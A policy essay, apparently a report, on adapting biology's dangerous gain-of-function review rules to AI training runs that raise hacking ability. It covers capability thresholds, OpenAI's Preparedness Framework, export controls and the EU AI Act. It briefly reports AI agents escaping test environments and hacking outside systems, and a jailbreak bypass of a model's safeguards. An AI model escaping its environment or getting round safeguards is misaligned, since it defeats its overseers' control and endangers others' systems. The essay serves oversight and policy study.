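**General coding training.** Suppose a leading lab trains its next general model on coding and reasoning, with no hacking exercises and without seeking any of the outcomes. After Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the lab could still hardly deny a substantial risk of the first three, so the definition would cover the run.

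Such a rule would cover nearly every other major run at the leading labs for the same reason. When NIH applied the dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) definition in 2025, it suspended about 40 projects, and most biology research was unaffected. An AI ban with the same wording would stop the development of general models, and with it all their uses unrelated to security.

Removing the phrase about substantial risk would only postpone the problem, because the definition would still cover a run that achieved an outcome. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist whose work unexpectedly appears to be DGOF research must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A lab could follow a similar rule by testing the unfinished model at intervals. But to resume training, the lab would need a way to keep improving the model's coding without improving its hacking, and the two skills overlap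 heavily.

The CTF-Dojo team openly set out to make models better at finding vulnerabilities by training them on practice hacking challenges. But even its best model failed most of the contest problems in its tests, and was a long way from being able to break into a company. The project would probably not meet the condition about consequences, so it would fall outside the definition, which seems right.

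The answer might change if a lab used the same training records on a much stronger model. The definition would have to specify whether it applies to the improvement in hacking ability or to the level the model reaches. Counting only the improvement could exempt a small but important gain in a model that was already dangerous, while counting only the final level would cover any further training of that model, even training to improve its poetry. A better rule would cover a run only if the model ends at a high level and the run raises its hacking ability or makes that ability easier to use.

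OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days and to combine exploits into one attack, so the definition would cover that training because of its purpose. The training changed the model's willingness to carry out offensive requests more than it changed the model's skill. The general model nearly always refused such requests.

The seventh outcome would cover that change, but it might also cover a routine correction to a model that refuses too many legitimate requests from defenders. A ban on the whole run could also block useful safety training. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorized targets as well as to find flaws.

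The three runs come out differently depending on which trigger a regulator chooses:

| Training run | Lab's aim alone | Full DGOF wording | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General coding training at a leading lab | Not covered | Covered, along with most other major runs | Covered if the model passes the threshold |
| CTF-Dojo | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Covered | Covered | Covered if it passes, but the general model might pass too |

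A rule based on aims alone would cover a small project with a modest result but miss the training behind some of the most capable hacking models.

### Would a capability threshold do better?

A rule could use a capability threshold and apply, for instance, once a model breaks into a hardened practice network in more than a certain share of attempts. It would treat a general model and a cyber model alike if they were equally capable, and it would exempt weak models regardless of what their developers intended.

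The main drawback is that a test can only find an ability that a model already has, whereas DURC review comes before the dangerous thing exists. Labs could test during training and use the previous model's results as a guide, but the ability can increase suddenly, as it did on the Zero Energy network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

A single score can also mislead because it depends on the test conditions, as GPT-5.5's two very different ExploitGym results suggest. A regulator would have to fix those conditions in advance, or a lab near the limit could choose the ones that suited it.

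Which models a rule rejects also depends on how their responses are scored. Riegler and colleagues used a group of small models to generate 225 attacks on each of two older chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to get harmful instructions from them. An AI judge rated 40.0 percent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a team member who read those responses found no harmful instructions that anyone could act on. For GPT-4o, human review lowered the rate only from 60.9 to 45.8 percent. A rule that rejected any model above 30 percent on the AI judge's score would have rejected both.

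One person did that reading, in a single pass. Automated graders using a published scoring guide found harmful content in 1.9 to 11.6 percent of the Claude Sonnet 4 responses they scored, far less than they found from GPT-4o. The experiment measured safeguards. Hacking tests are less prone to this error if a program can check for a hidden flag.

### Does the capability belong to the model?

Riegler and colleagues raise a deeper objection to measuring a model's capability, arguing that offensive capability belongs to the model, the tools around it and the test together, so a single score should not be attributed to the model. They are criticizing policies that restrict access to particular models, such as the US order that led Anthropic to suspend two of them in June 2026, but the objection applies equally to a rule about training.

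Their evidence comes from a small program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws. They built a set of tools around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The tools searched the code for suspicious patterns, ran the program on human-written test inputs, and detected memory errors. Together, the model and tools found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

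The team then switched off the handmade parts and left the model to find the nine flaws itself. The model triggered none of them. It pointed to two of the faulty lines but identified the type of flaw correctly in only one. Conventional software had therefore done nearly all the earlier work, which a careless report would have credited to AI.

The perfect score comes from one artificial program, and the team had refined its tools over five versions against the same nine flaws. Riegler and colleagues therefore treat the score as a case study and rely on the gap between the two setups. They also cite AgentFlow, a project on stronger models. On a test of 89 tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the software around it.

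The best reply is that a regulator can hold the tools and the test constant and change only the model. The main ExploitGym experiment compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 this way, so the gap between their scores is evidence about the models, even if neither score is a fixed property of them. Riegler and colleagues did not vary the size of their model, and they do not claim that tools matter more than models.

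A lab's own test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may have better tools or more time. Riegler and colleagues concede that this makes restricting a model a rational precaution, and that a lab has no way to judge the risk before release other than its own tests. They also propose that labs publish their test conditions and give outsiders the resources to run stronger tests. Because tests can understate a model's capability, there is reason to set the threshold in a training rule well below the dangerous level.

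A training threshold would not cover people who build a system around an existing model without training it. AgentFlow's developers used an open-weight model and an automated search for better tools, and found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. Riegler and colleagues want whoever assembles such a system to be responsible for assessing it, but they acknowledge that anyone with the expertise can build and share one.

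## Who would review the training, and what would make a lab comply?

The companies that train the leading AI models also review that training. Outside organizations test some models, but only when a lab lets them. No US law requires a lab to get approval before a training run. Governments have more power once a lab wants to sell a model. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability in the EU.

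### OpenAI's internal review

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards for risky models. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools but no human help, it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets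 given only a general goal.

The review has four steps:

1. Staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If it has, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards, and the leadership decides.

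This process usually starts when OpenAI plans to deploy a model, either to customers or, for some powerful agents, inside the company. OpenAI tests an unfinished model only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. It also starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but that work doesn't include deciding whether to train the model. In biology, by contrast, scientists have to classify an experiment before applying for funding.

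OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The biology policies do not allow a university to relax its precautions when another laboratory has been careless.

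### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI had to apply the halt rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

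According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but some Astra training continued under tighter security. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause began before the announcement about Astra, so the finding it announced can't have triggered the pause.

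OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, is dated two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting it. NIH also had to wait for new rules when the White House ordered them for biology, but it suspended the projects it had flagged until those rules and a review body existed. OpenAI kept developing Astra while it revised its framework.

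Still, OpenAI disclosed the finding before release and accepted what it called great cost and delay, although no law required it to stop. Its review had some effect, but the people who wanted the model also decided how long the stop should last.

### Who can stop a run that is under way?

In practice, whoever is on call may decide whether to stop a run. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in.

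OpenAI has since changed the default. A likely breach of a critical security boundary now triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Biologists have a similar duty to halt an experiment that turns unexpectedly dangerous, but they must also tell their funder, who is outside the laboratory.

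Anthropic and Google DeepMind also kept the decision in-house under the policies they had in 2025. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels", including one for hacking, and the company's governance bodies judged the safeguards.

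None of these arrangements would meet the 2026 biology policy's requirement for a committee of at least five people with no conflicts of interest. A lab could exclude anyone who worked on the training run, but if it pays its staff partly in shares, it would struggle to find five employees with no stake in the result. Biology has a weaker version of the same problem, since committee members often work for the university that would receive the grant, but a funding agency that won't earn money from the experiment makes the final decision.

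### What outside testers can and can't do

Several outside organizations now test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research are private research groups.

Their access can be extensive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat that model's safeguards before its launch. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. METR and Redwood Research worked with OpenAI to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident and planned to publish their own report.

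But none of these organizations can demand access to a model, stop a training run or block a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether a model needs outside testing and arranges it "when available and feasible." The testers' main power is to publish a critical report that could embarrass a lab, but a lab that expects one can refuse access next time. Federal inspectors of select agents do not depend on a laboratory's goodwill for access.

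These groups also tend to get involved only once a model is nearly finished or something has gone wrong. To review training, they would need access to unfinished models and some authority to act on what they found.

### Substitutes for the grant

In biology, a refusal from the funding agency often ends the experiment. The leading AI labs live on money from investors and customers, so there is no grant for the government to withhold. It has to rely on other means of pressure:

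| Lever | What it reaches | When it acts | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Companies that want federal contracts | When the government signs or ends a contract | Pressure only |
| June 2026 executive order | Models that developers volunteer | Up to 30 days before the first release to partners | None |
| Export controls | Access by foreign nationals, including staff | Immediately | Can disrupt a run by excluding staff |
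| California and New York laws | Large developers | Through published plans and incident reports | Can penalize a lab for breaking its own plan |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Mostly after release, with some earlier duties | Fines and loss of the EU market |

Government purchasing is the closest equivalent to a grant. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* lists it among the administration's main ways of governing AI. The government could refuse to buy from any lab that trained hacking models without an outside review.

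So far the government has used this power for a different purpose. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* connects that dispute to negotiations over a contract for classified systems. The threat would also be weaker whenever the government needed the lab's product. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the dependence as mutual, because Washington relies on the labs for its strategic edge and for a rising stock market.

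### The executive order on AI cyber threats

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify. Because this capability threshold is classified, outsiders can't check whether it is set at the right level.

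The rest is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

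The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. But it ties the period of government access to a planned release, and a model that a company keeps for internal use has no release date. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the order's timetable would not have applied to it. Borelli wants the president to close this gap.

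A mandatory system would need a stronger legal basis. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. The details of the voluntary system are hard to assess. The administration reportedly finished its framework for developers in early August but refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

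### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used its existing export control powers to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it turned both models off for everyone.

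The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had only identified some vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. Anthropic also says the government's letter contained no specific details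 of the security concern.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejected more harmless requests. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Riegler and colleagues report that it attached conditions on detecting security risks, working on common standards and reporting malicious activity.

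The episode showed that the government can take a model off the market within hours. It also showed the need for an agreed standard, since officials had helped test Fable 5 before its launch and still had no shared way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale that scores such bypasses from 0 to 4, based on how much capability a bypass adds, how many tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A bypass scores 0 if a public tool could do the same under comparable conditions. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding would probably have scored 0.

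Export controls are poorly suited to reviewing training. The directive limited who could use the two models but didn't forbid Anthropic from training them further. It also applied to foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt work on an unreleased model, but a lab with enough American staff could continue. Such an order would restrict researchers by nationality, which has little to do with whether a training run is safe.

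It did influence Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the "voluntary" system has become licensing in practice. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI, which complied, as saying it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default." Both cases concerned release, so a lab could satisfy the government and still train whatever it liked for its own use.

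### State laws that enforce a lab's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, including models they never release.

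The law doesn't require outside approval, but it can make a company's voluntary promises legally binding. If a company's published plan includes a rule to halt development at a certain level, ignoring that rule could violate the law. The company can avoid this by writing a vaguer plan or revising the one it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says risk assessment "may take place" during development, which leaves the company free to wait. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that can afford to train a leading model.

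New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Its requirements were due to take effect in January 2027.

### The EU's powers and the research exemption

The EU can compel labs to do more than any of the US arrangements can. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their availability. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American lab that refuses public money is still subject to these powers unless it gives up its European customers.

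One duty can begin before training ends. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the AI Act's criterion for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion if its training used more than a certain amount of compute. A lab usually knows how much compute it plans to use, so the Commission could learn about a large run early. The duty doesn't give the Commission a veto, and it wouldn't cover a small run that made an existing model much better at hacking.

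It is less clear whether the law covers accidents during testing. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think this exempts the companies' internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. That word would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release.

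The Hugging Face case may test both readings, because it involved two models. The exemption more plausibly covers the unreleased prototype than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it would be harder to describe the test as research on an unreleased product.

On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. If the companies win the argument about the exemption, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over the training and testing that come first.

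### Would a 90-day review be fast enough?

The new federal review body for biology has 90 days to make a recommendation, the same period as in the abandoned draft of the AI order. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the "time horizon" of AI models on largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

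At that rate, the time horizon grows by about 77 percent in 90 days. The best public models had reached 27 hours in November, so the best might reach about 48 hours by the end of a 90-day review that started then, or about 33 hours by the end of a 30-day review.

Reviewers of a planned run have to judge it mainly by tests of earlier models, and those results go out of date quickly, even though the model under review would not become more dangerous while it waited. A 90-day review that began on the day of GPT-5.6's reported clearance would have ended about a month after the date on GPT-6 Astra's system card. Results from the older model would have been a poor guide, as the gap between the two models on the Zero Energy network shows.

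METR's trend is only a rough measure here because it covers software work in general, and hacking ability can grow faster or slower. It also tracks the best models over time, so it can't predict what a particular training run will produce.

A regulator could avoid some of the delay by approving a lab's program instead of each run. Reviewers would check the lab's isolation, tests and stopping rules, and the lab could then train until an unfinished model crossed a set threshold. OpenAI is doing something like this internally, holding back its largest run while it gathers evidence from smaller ones. Labs also plan their biggest runs well in advance, so much of a review could happen during preparation.

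Writing the rules may be a bigger problem than applying them. The White House took more than 14 months to replace its 2024 biology policy. At METR's rate, that is enough time for about four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. A law that named particular tests or scores would need a quick way to update them.

### Would security agencies gain too much power?

The agencies that know the most about hacking also hack for the government. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the executive order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also has its own use for hacking models, so it is not a neutral judge of who else should have them.

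Leicht expects this power to grow without any new law. Once officials have four weeks with a model before anyone else gets it, they can always find a reason to take longer. As more of the evidence becomes classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. The Center for American Progress is more worried about political abuse. In its hypothetical examples, an administration gives only one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor's.

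The best argument for the security agencies is that the danger is real and companies can't promise to prevent it. A lab can say bypasses of its safeguards will be rare, or that copying its model would take time, but Leicht doubts either answer will satisfy an intelligence official. Leicht accepts that the government will take more control, and wants to divide that control rather than fight it.

Keeping civilian agencies such as CAISI involved would let Congress and the public see more of what happens. Congress could also pass a law soon, before informal practice becomes hard to change. Leicht favors a House bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would give outside evaluators a role. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a government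 power to block unsafe deployments, as long as a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. These proposals would need to cover training explicitly, because a power to block deployments would not apply to models a lab uses only internally.

The Federation of American Scientists has a narrower proposal, in which federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models and government agencies would make the final decision. These centers don't depend on the developers' money, which removes one conflict of interest. But many work for the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the security agencies. Private evaluators have the opposite problem as long as the labs control their access to the models. A law that guaranteed them access and paid them from a common fund would make them more independent of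 both the labs and the agencies.

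## Would this training pass the risk and benefit tests used for pathogens?

A proposal to train a model specifically for hacking would probably not pass as things stand. P3CO required a project to satisfy all eight of its criteria. The proposal would pass three and fail three, and nobody can yet say whether it would pass the other two. The lab could fix two of the failures, but the most important criterion, whether the benefits justify the risks, is one of the two that remain unresolved.

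Suppose a leading lab wants to train its newest general model further, with the same aims OpenAI had for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The lab would reward the model for finding zero-days and combining exploits into complete attacks. It would keep the weights private and sell access to approved defenders.

| P3CO criterion | Equivalent for the cyber model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound science | Outside experts find the training plan sound | Pass |
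| 2. Credible source of a pandemic | Attackers will probably get the same ability anyway | Pass, with a reservation |
| 3. Benefits justify risks | The repairs prevent more harm than the model causes | No answer yet |
| 4. No safer alternative | Nothing less dangerous would help defenders as much | Fail on current evidence |
| 5. Safe and secure work | The lab has shown that it can contain the model | Fail on the record of 2026 |
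| 6. Responsible communication | The lab tells software makers about flaws privately | Pass |
| 7. Funding that allows oversight | The government can supervise the work throughout | Fail |
| 8. Ethically justifiable | The people who bear the risk are treated fairly | No answer yet |

Outside experts could readily approve the science, since CTF-Dojo showed that even a little practice with automatic checks improves a model's hacking. The lab could meet the communication criterion by promising to report flaws privately before publishing anything.

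OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to meet the criterion for safe work in 2026, when their models escaped from tests. Better isolation could help them meet it. The funding criterion is harder to meet because their training doesn't depend on government grants.

The ethical question depends partly on who bears the risk. A hospital with old equipment could suffer badly if attackers got hold of the model, and it might gain little from patches it is slow to install.

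### The case for teaching models to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues make the fullest case for the benefits in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). Terry Yue Zhuo also led the CTF-Dojo project.

The argument starts with the cost of skilled labor. Building a sophisticated exploit can take an expert months, so attackers either concentrate on a few valuable targets or run crude automated attacks on thousands. A small company with obscure software is fairly safe because studying that software isn't worth an expert's time. AI agents remove that protection because they can attack thousands of targets at little extra cost, so the attacker profits even if most attempts fail. Once inside, an agent can read the victim's files and work out what would be most valuable to steal or hold for ransom.

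Zhuo and colleagues then argue that safeguards on models can't prevent this. Removing exploits from the training data doesn't remove the general reasoning a model can use to work out an attack. A little further training can undo a model's refusals. Filters that check one message at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Restricting access works only until someone publishes, leaks or copies a comparable model.

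If AI attacks are inevitable, defenders need to know how they will happen. Tools that list possible flaws don't reliably show which ones an attacker could use, whereas an offensive model can try them. Zhuo and colleagues want better tests that cover a whole attack, and agents that learn from practice instead of following a script written by experts. They also want developers to run the offensive model only in isolated, audited practice networks, and to use what it finds to train separate models that only detect and repair flaws. Developers would release only the defensive models.

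They argue that unreliability may not keep criminals from using AI tools, since phishing kits were also unreliable at first and spread anyway. They accept that AI progress might stall, but think it is risky to plan on that.

Their forecast has held up well. The paper, published in February, gave the best score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, as 28.9 percent. In August the Chinese company Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had trained on hacking practice, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

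The proposal for strict limits is harder to defend. The paper argues that restricted models can leak or be copied, but its own proposal relies on restrictions to keep offensive models safe. The paper doesn't estimate how often those restrictions would fail. Its proposal is also stricter than the plan in the example, where the lab would sell the offensive model itself to customers.

### Flaws that models found and developers fixed

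Some of the best evidence that these models help defenders comes from Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser during two weeks of work with its maker, Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which Anthropic notes is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

In April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 more unknown flaws in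 Firefox and suggested fixes.

This is strong evidence for giving defenders capable models, but much weaker evidence for cyber training. As far as outsiders know, neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview was trained specifically for hacking. GPT-6 Cyber was, but the count of 81 doesn't show how many of those flaws GPT-6 Astra would also have found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also attributes part of the improvement to better techniques for steering the models and filtering their reports. A reviewer should credit the proposed training only with the repairs that would not have happened without it.

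Firefox is also a favorable case because it has a professional security team and a quick way to send updates to users, while a lot of other software has neither.

### Why finding a flaw may not help

Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that installing a patch usually takes much longer than writing it. Administrators have good reasons to be careful, because an update may require a restart or interfere with other systems, and a faulty one can cause a widespread outage. Some hardware flaws have no easy patch. Zhuo and colleagues add that some infrastructure relies on barely maintained parts, such as the small computers built into equipment. If a device's maker has gone out of business, the device may never get another update, and discovering a flaw in it mostly helps attackers.

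Attackers can even use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla's repairs appear in Firefox's public code before the updated browser reaches users. The team gave the model GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack, and it succeeded against all six. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer once the user visited a web page.

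Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it, so the experiment also helped defenders. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the team spent about $100,000.

Hiding the source code gives only partial protection. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

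Real attackers use AI too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reported attacks on several government organizations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen, a consultancy, wants the United States to speed up its own AI offense and defense, but its examples make an earlier, calmer assessment out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental because their old methods still made money. Participants also said that defenders were slow to adopt AI because of compliance rules and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems, problems that a better hacking model would not solve.

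The damage so far has been smaller than some people feared. In the fall of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little seemed to have changed in the month or so after its release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stands by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but admits he is nervous about it. A month or two without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to adopt new tools, but it counts against the most alarming forecasts.

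### Does AI favor the attacker or the defender?

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to answer this by collecting arguments instead of building a single model. His 2025 review covers nine arguments that cyber conflict favors the attacker, nine that it favors the defender, and 48 broader propositions about how such conflict works. He then asked how each might change as AI improves and listed 44 possible effects.

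He concluded that there is no single answer. AI could help defenders by checking huge amounts of code that no human has the time or interest to review, and help attackers by finding flaws faster than anyone can patch them, especially in hardware. Defenders can run powerful models on their own networks, while intruders have to limit their computing and data traffic to avoid notice. But attackers can usually tolerate more mistakes, since a company that disconnects the wrong machine harms itself.

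Lohn calls his judgments preliminary, and he made them before the large gains of 2026. Still, his review suggests that a panel should focus less on whether AI favors defenders in general than on which software a given model will examine, who will fix the flaws in that software and how soon users will install the fixes.

### How the harms compare

A dangerous pathogen can kill people directly and copies itself, which is why the flu calculations reached more than a billion deaths at the top of their range. A stolen hacking model has no comparable path to mass death. Lohn notes that many experts regard the effects of past cyberattacks as small and reversible. A victim can often restore files from a backup, and one patch can protect every computer that installs it.

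Cyber harm is easier to start, though. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, explains that a model can find a flaw, write the exploit and use it directly, all within digital systems. Someone with a model's instructions for a pathogen must still get materials and equipment and make the procedure work in a laboratory. A reviewer should therefore expect misuse of a hacking model to be more likely than misuse of a published virus experiment, but usually much less severe.

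This contrast weakens when computers control something people need to stay alive. Restoring a hospital's files doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose treatment came too late, and a long power failure could kill people who depend on electrical equipment. Repairs may also become harder. Lohn warns that as AI systems replace manual controls, operators could lose the equipment and skills they need to take over in an emergency.

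Some malicious code also spreads by itself. The Morris worm escaped its creator's control in 1988. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals about two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. A conventional worm is mostly copies of one program, so defenders can learn to recognize it, but Lohn expects more advanced AI attackers to act more independently and to need more individual attention from defenders. Disconnecting a network's computers can still stop a worm at once, whereas people can't isolate themselves from one another so completely to stop a disease.

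### Would a safer kind of training do as well?

Under the fourth criterion, the lab would have to rule out less risky methods, such as training its model only to find and fix flaws. With that method, the lab would reward the model for locating a flaw, triggering it and writing a patch that passes the software's tests, but never for developing the flaw into an attack. A developer can often repair a flaw after seeing an input that merely crashes the program.

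Supporters of offensive training can reply that working exploits could help maintainers decide which vulnerabilities to repair first. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that gained extra privileges.

But the lab would have to show that it needed a specialized model to do this. GPT-5.6 Sol already had much of the skill but usually refused to use it. The lab might give defenders much of the benefit by relaxing such refusals for approved users, without training the model in new attacks. Training on repairs alone would also carry some risk, since a model that understands flaws better will probably be better at exploiting them.

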